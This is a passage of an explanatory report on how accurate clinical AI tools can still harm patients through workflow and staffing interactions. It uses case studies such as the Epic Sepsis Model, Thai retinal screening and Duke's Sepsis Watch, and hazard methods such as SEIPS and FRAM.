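# Hazards that arise when accurate AI tools enter clinical work

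## What an accuracy score tells a hospital and what it leaves out

Clinical AI tools take information about a patient and return something for staff to use, such as a risk score, a reading of a scan or a draft note. Many are clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or advice about a particular patient. Developers usually test a tool on stored records, compare its outputs with what turned out to be wrong with each patient, and publish the result as an accuracy score. Once a hospital starts using the tool, patients can be harmed even if it performs as well as it did in testing. An alert may reach someone who has no authority to treat, or arrive among so many others that nobody opens it.

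These tools are now common in US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals to a 2025 survey. Of these hospitals, 81% used some kind of AI. Predictive AI, which estimates what is likely to happen to a patient, was in use at 69%, and generative AI, which produces text, at 77%. The generative AI figure is high mainly because 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A third of hospitals used AI to summarise charts for handovers between nurses. A hospital counts as a user even if only one ward has the tool, so the percentages overstate how much of daily care involves AI. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, used a vendor's customer data instead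 of a survey. They found that by June 2025, 62.6% of hospitals using record software from Epic Systems, the market leader, had note-writing tools.

ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, reported that most hospitals evaluated predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of the models they ran. Presumably, hospitals use some models on patients without even a local accuracy check. The harder problem is that such a check covers little even when a hospital does carry it out.

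### One alert, from the record to the patient

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops, so it is an obvious target for prediction. Epic released its first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

Suppose a patient on a surgical ward is becoming septic. A nurse types in a pulse and a temperature, and the laboratory files a blood count. Every 15 minutes the model combines what is in the record into a score between 0 and 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on somebody's screen. That person has to notice it when she is free to attend to it, and decide whether she believes it. The patient's chances change only after somebody orders cultures and antibiotics, the pharmacy sends the drug, and a nurse gives it.

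An accuracy test checks how well a tool turns patient data into a score, and sometimes also checks the threshold for an alert. It uses the stored data as they are, although in live care a blood pressure taken at two o'clock may not enter the record until half past three. The test compares the scores with patients' final diagnoses. It doesn't measure whether an alert changed a patient's outcome, or what the clinician saw on the screen, thought, and did at the bedside.

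Researchers who study electronic records call this sequence an information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, lists its stages as using the system, retrieving information, deciding, acting and seeing a change in outcome, with no guarantee that one stage leads to the next. Losses compound across the stages. Suppose staff see 90% of correct alerts, believe 90% of those they see, act on 90% of those they believe, and treat the patient in time in 90% of the cases where they act. About 66% of correct alerts would then lead to timely treatment, and an accuracy test would not measure the loss of the rest.

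Hospitals have long used early warning scores, which combine vital signs to identify patients who are deteriorating. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that these scores separate high-risk from low-risk patients moderately to well. But the response systems built on them show at best small and inconsistent reductions in unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions. A failure between the score and treatment would explain that result, as would treatments that do little for patients who are already very ill. The overview cannot distinguish between these explanations.

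Few publications on health care AI measure workflow or process. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) charted 275 publications and found such measures in only 13 (4.7%). Its screening rules favoured reviews and papers on implementation, prospective evaluation and economic value, so a high share would have been expected.

### Four measures of accuracy

In 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine, a large academic health system, published a test of the first Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected the team's figures with those of other studies. The team's figures, given below, help explain the vocabulary.

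| Measure | Meaning | First Epic Sepsis Model, 2021 test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the patients who have the condition, the share that the tool flags | 33% |
| Specificity | Of the patients who do not have it, the share that the tool leaves alone | 83% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of the alerts, the share that are true | 12% |
| AUROC | The chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it | 0.63 |

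The accuracy figure vendors quote most often is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on where a hospital sets the alert threshold, so researchers can use it to compare models across sites. Patel and colleagues used it for that reason, but they warn that the same property makes it a poor guide to what happens on a ward. Staff see only the alerts that one threshold produces, not the model's ranking of patients.

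AUROC also does not depend on the size of the scores. If a software update halved every score, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but a threshold of 6 would catch far fewer people. AUROC also stays the same when a disease is rarer, but PPV falls, because with fewer sick patients among the same number of healthy ones, a larger share of the alerts is false.

Of the four measures, PPV comes closest to describing a nurse's experience. A PPV of 12% means staff must evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But PPV doesn't measure whether staff have time to evaluate all eight.

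### Hazards, and a test for sorting them

Safety engineers have terms for what an accuracy score leaves out. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In a hospital, the system is the patients, staff, equipment and software together. "A septic patient goes untreated for hours" is a hazard, even if the patient survives because she is young or because a doctor happens to walk past. "The nurse was distracted" is one possible cause of that hazard, not a hazard itself.

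Harm can come from a model error, which is an output that is wrong for the patient and the data the model was given. It can also come from an interaction hazard, which arises from how a tool, its users and the workflow combine, and can exist even when the output is right. Leveson and Thomas argue that accidents of this second kind are common in systems with a lot of software, and that engineers miss them when they examine each component separately. One of their examples is a car ferry service in Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The devices correctly detected that the cars were moving on the ferries with their engines off and disabled them, and the cars blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived. Nothing had broken, and the devices would have scored perfectly on a test of detection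 accuracy.

Most cases can be classified as model errors or interaction hazards by asking whether the harm would still have been possible had the output been right. Suppose a model gives a low score to a patient whose data clearly indicate sepsis, and staff rely on that score. This is a model error, because a correct output would have removed the danger. If the model correctly gives a high score but the alert goes to a doctor who went home an hour ago, the danger remains. This is an interaction hazard, and a more accurate model would not prevent it.

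In this question, "right" has to mean right for the data the model had. If a laboratory files one patient's blood result under another's name and the model correctly calculates a score from it, the model is not at fault, and the hospital should look at how data enters the record. It is also hard to call a risk estimate right or wrong for one person, since a patient with a 10% risk may or may not fall ill. The question works better for the alert, which is a yes or a no.

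Reviewers of this field broadly agree that the larger risks come from the combination of a tool and the organisation using it. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, found that view throughout the 25 reviews they examined. They caution that the reviews may draw on the same underlying papers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model as a test case

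The 2021 study mainly found that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), though people often cite it as proof that AI tools fail once they enter real hospitals. Correct output would have triggered an alert for those patients, so any harm from relying on the absence of an alert would result from the model's error, which better training for nurses would not have fixed. The study does not show how many patients were harmed, because the researchers compared scores with records, and clinicians recognised many of the missed cases unaided. The model did flag 183 patients (7% of the sepsis cases) whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

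Epic's own tests had given an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan team got 0.63. The gap came largely from how the two sides defined sepsis and dated its onset. Singh explained to the University of Michigan that Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed that way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis, but he said its definition of onset was not the one that matters to a patient.

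Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel and colleagues pooled three external studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval (0.61 to 0.70) entirely below Epic's range. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, so at least one evaluation matched the advertised performance. Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions at four health systems and found that the second did better at all of them. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

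The false alerts are harder to classify. The model raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations, and 88% of those alerts were false. On a strict reading of the sorting question, these are model errors too, since a model that was always right would never raise a false alert. But no hospital can buy such a model, and whether false alerts overwhelm the staff depends on several things besides the model.

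A model's measured performance depends partly on the threshold. Epic replied to the study that a higher threshold "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses", according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The reply is partly fair, but the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have pushed the share of missed cases above 67%. Performance also depends on how common the disease is. A later study at the same university used the same threshold and found almost the same AUROC, 0.62, but a PPV of 8% instead of 12%. Sepsis was less common among its patients, at 4.9% against 6.6%, which probably accounts for much of the difference in PPV.

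An accuracy score also leaves out whether a hospital has enough staff to respond to the alerts. The 2021 study's alerts averaged roughly 22 newly flagged patients a day. A dedicated sepsis team could probably examine that many. If the same alerts went to ward nurses in the middle of a medication round, many might go unread, including the true ones, even though the accuracy figures would be identical.

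A hospital can avoid the dispute by asking the sorting question about the best model it could realistically obtain, instead of a perfect one. If that model would still produce more alerts than the staff can answer, the hospital has an interaction hazard and should look at the threshold, the recipients and the staffing before blaming the software. If no threshold gives a tolerable balance of missed cases and false alarms, the hospital needs a different model. On the Michigan figures, the first Epic Sepsis Model looks much closer to the second situation, because it missed two out of three sepsis cases even at a threshold low enough to flag almost one hospitalisation in five.

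## Observing clinical work before the tool arrives

A hospital has to send someone to watch the work to learn what happens before data reach a model and after its output appears. Written procedures describe how the work is supposed to be done, which safety researchers call work-as-imagined. What staff do in practice, called work-as-done, differs when they are short of time or equipment. For example, nurses might be required to record vital signs every hour, but on a busy evening they write the numbers on paper and type them up at the end of the shift.

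An observer can follow one patient's data from the person who collects it to the person who acts on it, and then follow the patient. The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, which Pascale Carayon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published in 2006, is a good checklist for this. It treats care as a work system whose parts affect one another, and links that system to processes and their outcomes. A later version added the environment outside the organisation. The questions below apply the model to an AI tool.

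| Part of the work system | What to find out |
|---|---|
| People | Who collects the data, who will get the result, and what training do they have? What can patients manage? |
| Tasks | How long does each step take, and how many patients are waiting? |
| Tools and technology | Which devices, screens and alarms are already in use, and how reliable is the network? |
| Organisation | Who may order treatment, who covers nights and breaks, and who can overrule whom? |
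| Physical environment | How light, noisy and crowded is the room, and how far apart are the people who must talk? |
| External environment | Where do referred patients go, how do they get there, and what do regulators require? |

SEIPS helps an observer notice parts of the work she would otherwise miss. It doesn't rank the answers by importance or trace how a delay in one task affects the next. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is meant for tracing those effects.

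### Poor light, slow uploads and a second journey

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if untreated, so health services screen people with diabetes by photographing their retinas. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were "gradable", or clear enough to assess, so the test could not show what would happen to patients whose photographs were too unclear to assess.

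Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's retinal screening system in eleven Thai clinics. They visited regularly over eight months to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. A separate study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time.

They also recorded how screening worked without the system. Nurses photographed the eyes and emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Results usually came back one to two weeks later. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually waited days for an answer. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was abnormal, but not how severe the disease was. A system that graded the image while the patient was still in the clinic would have been a large improvement. Some nurses hoped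 it would also help them convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

Google had designed the system to reject images below a set quality, to protect its accuracy. But nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs and were frustrated when they believed the eye was healthy and the trip unnecessary.

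The internet connection caused further delay because the system processed images on remote servers. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, Engadget reported, and sometimes the connection failed altogether. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

When a photograph is too dark to show the retina, "ungradable" is the right output, but the patient still faces a second journey. That journey is an interaction hazard, not a model error. It is less clear whether the system was wrong to reject images that a specialist could have read. Beede (2020) pointed out in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that clinicians differ over what counts as gradable. A more permissive threshold might also have let the system miss disease. The research team instead changed the procedure so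 that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients the trip, but it only works where specialists have time for the extra reviews.

A hospital could find both problems without switching on the AI by collecting a week of ordinary photographs from each clinic, running the quality check on them, and timing some uploads during the morning rush. It should also record who takes the photographs. In a study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs were ungradable at primary care sites, where medical assistants took them, compared with 14.5% at specialty clinics with a trained photographer. The patients at the two types of site may also have differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

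Two years later, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) published an accuracy study of the Thai programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system's accuracy for vision-threatening disease was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked its readings, a difference that could be due to chance. The system was more sensitive, detecting 91.4% of cases against the specialists' 84.8%. Those figures alone would have given a hospital good reason to buy the system.

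The same sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. That total combines patients with signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so we can't tell from it how many travelled only because of a bad photograph. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician gives the share of rejected images in this study as 8% to 39%. If the range reflects differences between clinics, as seems likely, planning for the average would have left the clinic with the most rejections badly unprepared. The review also cites a long-standing rule of screening, that facilities to treat a disease should exist before anyone screens for it. An observer should therefore visit the hospital that will receive the referrals and ask how many more patients it can see each week.

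### How nurses at Duke made an alert usable

A team at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built a sepsis prediction tool called Sepsis Watch and arranged for outside researchers to study how staff worked with it. *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, a 2018 paper by an anthropologist who worked with the team before launch, drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Clinicians told her they feared alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after receiving many that need no action. They had reason to worry, because nurses had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier warning system at Duke, according to the paper.

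Sepsis Watch alerts reach doctors through a nurse. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), a paper by the team that developed and evaluated the tool, describes the process. The model scores patients in the emergency department, and a nurse checks the results on a dedicated iPad. If a patient is at high risk or already appears septic, the nurse telephones the emergency doctor responsible for that patient. The doctor decides whether to treat for sepsis, and if she does, the nurse uses the iPad to track the treatment until it is complete.

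This arrangement was meant to make someone responsible for every alert, but it depended on work that the plan did not describe. The calls came from rapid response nurses who did not see the patients they were calling about. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, the ethnographic report on the tool's use, writes that the calls reversed the usual hierarchy, since nurses were now raising possible diagnoses with senior doctors. Managers regarded the emergency department as the main place to catch sepsis, but its doctors did not consider the disease a priority there and complained that the tool limited their discretion.

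The nurses had to learn how to make the calls acceptable. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue it. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses used what they knew about the team's schedules and chose how to present a risk score to each doctor. Doctors sometimes asked why the tool had flagged a patient, and Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, said she "wouldn't have a good answer" (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*).

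Hospital managers said that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved the care of patients with sepsis. Royer notes that Elish and Watkins were unsure what had caused the improvement. Frequent phone calls about sepsis may have kept doctors alert to it, regardless of the model's scores. To separate the two effects, a hospital would need to compare the tool with similar calls made without it. If the calls caused much of the improvement, another hospital that installed the model but sent its alerts to a screen, instead of having someone call doctors, would get little of the benefit.

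An observer could have anticipated some of this by listening to how nurses and doctors already spoke on the phone and noting which calls led to action. She should also record what the nurses would be doing if they weren't watching an iPad, because a rapid response nurse who is chasing an emergency doctor can't be at another patient's bedside.

Each site needs its own observation because hospitals can build the same software into very different workflows. Bailey and colleagues (2020) studied two English hospitals that had adopted the same algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury. One hospital sent the output straight to the wards. According to *Organising new technologies*, a researcher's page about the study, the other sent it to specialist nurses who had the expertise to spot diagnostic errors. A wrong result could therefore get much further uncorrected in the first hospital than in the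 second.

### Results that arrive late or add to the noise

Timing matters even more when the decision is minutes away. Apollo, made by the Copenhagen company Cerebriu, analyses brain MRI scans during the examination and flags those that may be urgent. *Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026) follows a Danish hospital's preparations for Apollo from 2019 to 2024, drawing on about 60 hours of observation, six interviews and project documents.

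In January 2022, staff tried Apollo in the radiology department on eleven patient cases, and after an hour it had not finished analysing any of them. Manual uploading had failed to properly transfer a type of image critical for detecting stroke. Staff found the fault only because they tested Apollo on site, using the department's own connection. An IT technician there had already told the researchers that the scan never failed and that the problem was "always the connection". Switching to automatic transfer fixed the fault. In other early tests, processing sometimes took ten minutes. By 2023, the developers said that results arrived within two minutes of the end of a scan.

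The researchers learned as much from watching the department without Apollo. Every team said its patient was urgent, and the radiographers, who operate the scanners, had to decide who went first. One patient with a suspected stroke was too low on the list until a neurologist phoned, because somebody had mislabelled the booking. On another occasion, a consultant searched the examination rooms for a patient whose location was missing from the computer system. Reading the scan faster would not have helped in either case. The hospital also could not dissolve or remove clots, so for some patients an early flag would presumably help only if it led to an earlier transfer.

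The neuroradiologist who tried Apollo wanted it on a separate screen, because extra browser tabs would have disrupted the layout he or she relied on to read scans. The neuroradiologist found the red highlighting stressful, and it sometimes stayed on cases someone had already reviewed. The ranking seemed useful to the neuroradiologist for busy shifts, but not for days when only one or two brain scans were waiting. An observer who visits only on a quiet afternoon, or only on the worst night of the month, could easily misjudge such a tool.

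Intensive care staff have far more signals to attend to. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) spent 25 hours over three days in a US cardiothoracic intensive care unit, which treats patients after heart and chest surgery. All 14 of the nurses, doctors and other clinicians they interviewed brought up alarm fatigue. One nurse estimated that 85% of alarms were false and said that staff still had to check each one. The researchers noted six infusion pumps, several monitors, a ventilator, a blood-filtering machine and a bed alarm around a single patient.

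Staff in the unit had learned to recognise alarms by their tone, and called them red, yellow or blue according to the danger. Red meant a patient might be in immediate danger. If a new tool used red for a complication it predicted several hours ahead, staff might run to a patient who was in no immediate danger, or start to take red less seriously. A designer who had only studied patient records would not know about the colours.

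The unit already had a sepsis prediction tool in its record system, but participants said they rarely used it. They considered it inaccurate for their patients because cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, can look like sepsis. If they were right, alerts caused by this resemblance were model errors. One clinician also recalled sepsis alerts in previous jobs that arrived about four hours after the patient's condition had changed. Nurses in this unit said they could fall behind with charting when the unit was busy, which would delay the output of even an accurate model. Barry and colleagues did not measure the tool's accuracy or the charting delay, but a hospital could measure both from its own records in a few days.

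### Changes after the observer leaves

Work-as-done changes, so a tool that suited a department when someone studied it may not suit it later. Yeow (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, describes a chatbot that a Southeast Asian hospital of about 2,000 beds introduced and then abandoned. Staff used it on their phones to look up rosters, drug information and guidelines. In an emergency department pilot, it cut the time to find who was on duty from 2–3 minutes to 5–10 seconds. The hospital launched it more widely in December 2023.

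Management bought 1,000 licences for a staff of 6,000 and gave the first ones mainly to senior doctors, many of whom had office computers and didn't need a phone app. When the project team gave licences to junior doctors and nurses, who moved around the hospital all day, use rose fourfold. An observer could have seen who needed the app before the launch by noting which staff usually sat at a desk.

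Keeping the chatbot's information current was harder. Each department had to upload its own documents, which meant extra work for people who gained nothing obvious from it. After the launch, the agency that ran the hospital's IT began to require approval for every upload and could not keep up with the requests. Around July 2024, the hospital moved its rosters, which staff looked up more than anything else, to a new app that could not connect to the chatbot. Without current rosters, many users could no longer reach the right person through the chatbot, so they switched to the new app. The hospital shut the chatbot down in February 2025.

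Yeow's team interviewed 16 people and read the minutes of 19 meetings, and reported no harm to patients. But a chatbot that names yesterday's on-call doctor is a hazard if a nurse relies on it in an emergency. The team grouped the causes under goals, people, processes, technology and infrastructure. Goals are a sensible addition to the SEIPS checklist, because the hospital had set out to speed up access to information for some people who already had it. An observer should also ask the IT department which systems it plans to replace in the next two years, and ask whoever will update the tool's data whether they have agreed to do so.

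### What to write down, and how far to trust it

Before anyone configures the tool, the observer should be able to describe the work in terms specific enough to affect a setting. For a sepsis tool on a surgical ward, some of the notes might read as follows (the figures are invented):

- Nurses take vital signs every four hours and enter them 10 to 70 minutes later. Evenings are slowest.
- After 8 p.m. one doctor covers four wards. She usually arrives within 20 minutes, unless she is in theatre.
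- Nurses phone her about low blood pressure. They save lesser worries for her next visit.
- In one hour, a nurse received 22 alarms and messages and had to act on three.
- Antibiotics come from a pharmacy on another floor and take 45 minutes to arrive.

Vital signs are recorded so infrequently that a score updated every 15 minutes will mostly stay the same unless new laboratory results come in. The alert needs a second recipient for when the doctor is in theatre. If it goes to a nurse, the hospital has to specify whether she should phone at once, because she currently tends to wait when the problem is less serious than low blood pressure. The pharmacy delay may be longer than the time the model can save. Keeping a first dose on the ward would reduce that delay without any AI.

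Notes like these come from a few shifts and a few people, and small qualitative studies are good at showing that a problem exists and how it arises, but poor at estimating how often it occurs. All 14 participants in the cardiothoracic unit mentioned alarm fatigue, which is strong evidence that it troubled staff there. But the 85% figure for false alarms is one nurse's impression, which an observer with a tally sheet could replace with a count. Barry and colleagues used their observations only as background to the interviews, so their findings mostly reflect what people said. Their participants also had not seen a prototype, and people are often bad at predicting how they will react to new software.

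The choice of participants and observers also affects the results. The unit's leaders helped to choose whom Barry and colleagues interviewed. Staff may follow procedures more closely when a researcher is in the room, which would hide the shortcuts the researcher came to find. Several of the researchers also had a stake in the product. Beede worked for Google, Sendak and colleagues built Sepsis Watch, and Nielsen managed projects for Apollo's maker during part of her fieldwork. This makes their unfavourable findings more believable, but a hospital should be slower to accept their accounts of how well the fixes worked.

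None of these ethnographies compared hospitals that observed the work first with hospitals that did not, so they cannot show how much harm observation prevents. The case for observing first rests on what observation uncovered and how little effort it took. The fieldwork in the cardiothoracic unit took two researchers three days.

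## Mapping how daily work varies with the FRAM method

FRAM is a way to work out how variations in daily work combine to affect a patient. For example, an observer's notes might show that nurses chart vital signs late and that one doctor covers four wards at night, but they won't show what happens to a patient when both occur on the same evening. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, first proposed FRAM in 2004 to explain accidents, and later turned it into a general method for describing how people carry out a task.

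Hollnagel (2018) argues in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that work goes well and goes badly for much the same reasons. Staff rarely have all the time, equipment and information they need, so they make approximate adjustments that are nearly always good enough. An analyst should therefore find out how a task normally succeeds before asking why it might fail. Accident investigators, by contrast, usually look for a part that broke or a person who made a mistake. Hollnagel's approach suits a hospital about to install an AI tool, because there is no accident to investigate yet.

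### Functions and their six aspects

The analyst first decides which activity to model and why, then lists its functions. A function is something that people, an organisation or a machine must do to get a result, and its name starts with a verb, as in "to chart vital signs". Hollnagel recommends starting with four to six main functions and covering the whole activity before going into detail on any of them.

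The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects. The table applies them to a constructed example, a surgical ward where nurses write vital signs on paper during a round and type them up afterwards.

| Aspect | Meaning | For "to chart vital signs" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function works on, or what starts it | Readings on paper |
| Output | What the function produces | Vital signs in the record |
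| Precondition | What must be true beforehand, but does not start the function | The nurse has logged in |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | A free computer and the nurse's time |
| Control | What guides or regulates the function | The ward's charting policy |
| Time | When the function must happen, or how long it may take | Before handover at 7.30 p.m. |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is also an aspect of the other, so analysts do not draw the links by hand. "Vital signs in the record" is the output of charting and the input to the sepsis model, so a delay in charting can delay the score. An analyst who recorded only inputs and outputs would produce an ordinary flow chart and miss, for example, that charting competes with other tasks for the nurse's time.

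Every aspect must connect to some other function, and Hollnagel's free software puts a red ring around any that don't. If the sepsis model produces an alert and no function has that alert as an input, either the analyst has forgotten something or nobody on the ward has the job of answering it. *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare* (Sujan, Pickup and colleagues, 2022), a review of five FRAM studies, describes a similar gap found in a study of blood-thinning drugs before heart and chest surgery. One hospital had arranged for patients to see all the relevant specialists in a single visit, but relied on them to remember to change their medicines on the right day before the operation. Staff suggested an automatic text message.

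The analyst also has to limit how far the model extends. The charting policy must come from a function such as "to write the charting policy", but the policy will not change during one evening. The analyst can therefore treat this as a background function, which means leaving aspects other than its output blank and assuming that it stays constant, though the policy may still be a bad one.

### How small delays combine

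Next, the analyst describes how each function's output varies. *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management* (McNab, Freestone and colleagues, 2018), a study of sepsis care in Scotland, describes outputs by timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). On the constructed ward, the description might look like this.

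| Function | Output and where it goes | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| To measure vital signs | Readings on paper, the input to charting | Every four hours; a round of eight patients takes about 50 minutes |
| To chart vital signs | Vital signs in the record, the input to scoring | 10 to 70 minutes after measurement |
| To score the patient | An alert, the input to answering it | Hardly at all; the model runs every 15 minutes |
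| To hand over patients | A night nurse in charge, a precondition for answering alerts at night | Starts at 7.30 p.m. and lasts 20 to 50 minutes |
| To answer the alert | A phone call, the input to the doctor's review | Within minutes, or much later if nurses are handing over |
| To review the patient | An order for antibiotics | Slower after 8 p.m., when one doctor covers four wards |

The table lists what could happen. The analyst then follows the couplings through one set of conditions to see how the work unfolds on a particular evening. Hollnagel calls this an instantiation of the model.

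On a quiet evening, a nurse measures a patient's vital signs at 6.15 and charts them at 6.55. At 7.00 the model correctly flags the patient for sepsis. The nurse sees the alert and phones the doctor at 7.05, 50 minutes after taking the measurements.

On a busier evening, she takes the same patient's readings at 6.15, but two other patients need help after the round and she doesn't chart the readings until 7.20, after she has printed the handover sheet. The model flags the patient at 7.30, as she sits down with the night nurse, and the alert goes to the day nurse's handset. The night nurse finds it at 8.25, when she first opens the patient's record, and phones the doctor at 8.30. By then one doctor is covering four wards, and she takes 20 minutes to arrive. The antibiotics take another 45 minutes to come from the pharmacy, so the patient gets the first dose no earlier than 9.35 p.m.

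Charting happened 25 minutes later on the busy evening than on the quiet one, but the phone call came 85 minutes later. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance. Several functions vary in ordinary ways nobody would report as a failure, and when those variations coincide, they produce a much larger effect. Variations can also cancel out. If the day nurse had thought the patient looked ill and phoned the doctor at 6.20, the late charting would have done no harm.

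This is an interaction hazard because the score was right for the data the model had, and an accuracy test would count the patient as correctly flagged.

### Deciding what to change

In the last step, the analyst proposes ways to monitor and manage the variation. Hollnagel (2017) lists indicators, barriers and design changes. *Introduction to FRAM*, on the method's official website, describes the aim as damping variation that may lead to unwanted results and amplifying variation that may lead to wanted ones.

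An obvious change on the constructed ward would be to make nurses chart every patient at the bedside. But they have a reason for charting in batches. If each log-in takes two minutes, eight of them would lengthen the round by 16 minutes, and the last patient would be measured later. The couplings suggest some less costly changes:

- Nurses enter a worrying reading at once and leave the rest until after the round. The ward has to write down what counts as worrying.
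- The ward moves the round to 5 p.m. With the same 65-minute charting delay as on the busy evening, the model would flag the patient at 6.30 and the nurse could phone at 6.35. That is 80 minutes after the measurement instead of 135. The analyst should check what else nurses do at five.
- Alerts go to whoever is responsible for the patient at that moment, and the day nurse reads out any unanswered ones at handover.
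- The screen shows when the nurse took the readings, so that the night nurse knows they are two hours old and repeats them.

Monitors that send readings straight to the record would remove the charting delay, but somebody would then have to check that each monitor was assigned to the right patient. This new function will vary too. The ward should also protect helpful variation, such as nurses phoning about a patient who looks ill before there is a score. If they start waiting for the score, the tool will have made care slower.

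To find out whether the changes work, the ward could track the delay between measuring and charting, and how many alerts stay unopened until after handover. If the record holds only the time of entry, nurses would also need to note the time of measurement, at least for a trial week.

### Infusions in an English intensive care unit

Published studies have found the same kind of adjustment in real wards. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes work with a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands, where staff wanted to know how automation could help them give drugs and fluids into a vein. Clinicians from the unit and safety specialists met about once a month between September 2018 and May 2019 and built a model with 38 functions.

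Ideally, a nurse works from a written prescription that gives all the details, including the dose and rate. The team found that this was not always possible, though they did not count how often. In an emergency, the doctor gives the order aloud and writes it up later. At other times, a continuous infusion is about to run out while the doctors are busy elsewhere, and the nurse keeps it going, expecting a new order. Some orders just ask for "fluids". The nurse then has to judge whether the missing details matter, given how potent and how urgent the drug is. The doctor's location also matters, because checking with her is easy if she is at the next bed and hard if she is on another ward.

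These adjustments create work later. A nurse who has given a drug on a spoken order has to make sure a written order follows. Staff check again at shift handover, when they go through the patient's prescription chart, infusions and results.

The rules sometimes conflicted. A second nurse was supposed to check each infusion before it started, but nurses were also not supposed to leave their own patients. They settled this by judging the risk. A trainee giving a high-risk drug would get a thorough check, while an experienced nurse giving a low-risk one might get a brief confirmation, sometimes after the infusion had begun. Some patients needed 10 to 20 infusions at once but had too few intravenous lines for them all, so nurses chose which drugs to give first. They might run one faster than normal, or use a site in poor condition because delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

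Furniss and colleagues chose not to label any of this variation good or bad. They warn designers against building software around the written rule alone. A system that prevented nurses from giving a drug before a formal prescription "could be disastrous in urgent cases". The warning is convincing because it follows from what the unit's staff already did to keep patients safe.

The study covers one unit, and the project's nurse was the clinician most closely involved in the analysis. The team did not test any changes. They deliberately left out ordinary slips, such as doing the right thing to the wrong object, so a hospital that used only this style of FRAM could miss those slips.

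### Suspected sepsis in Scottish primary care

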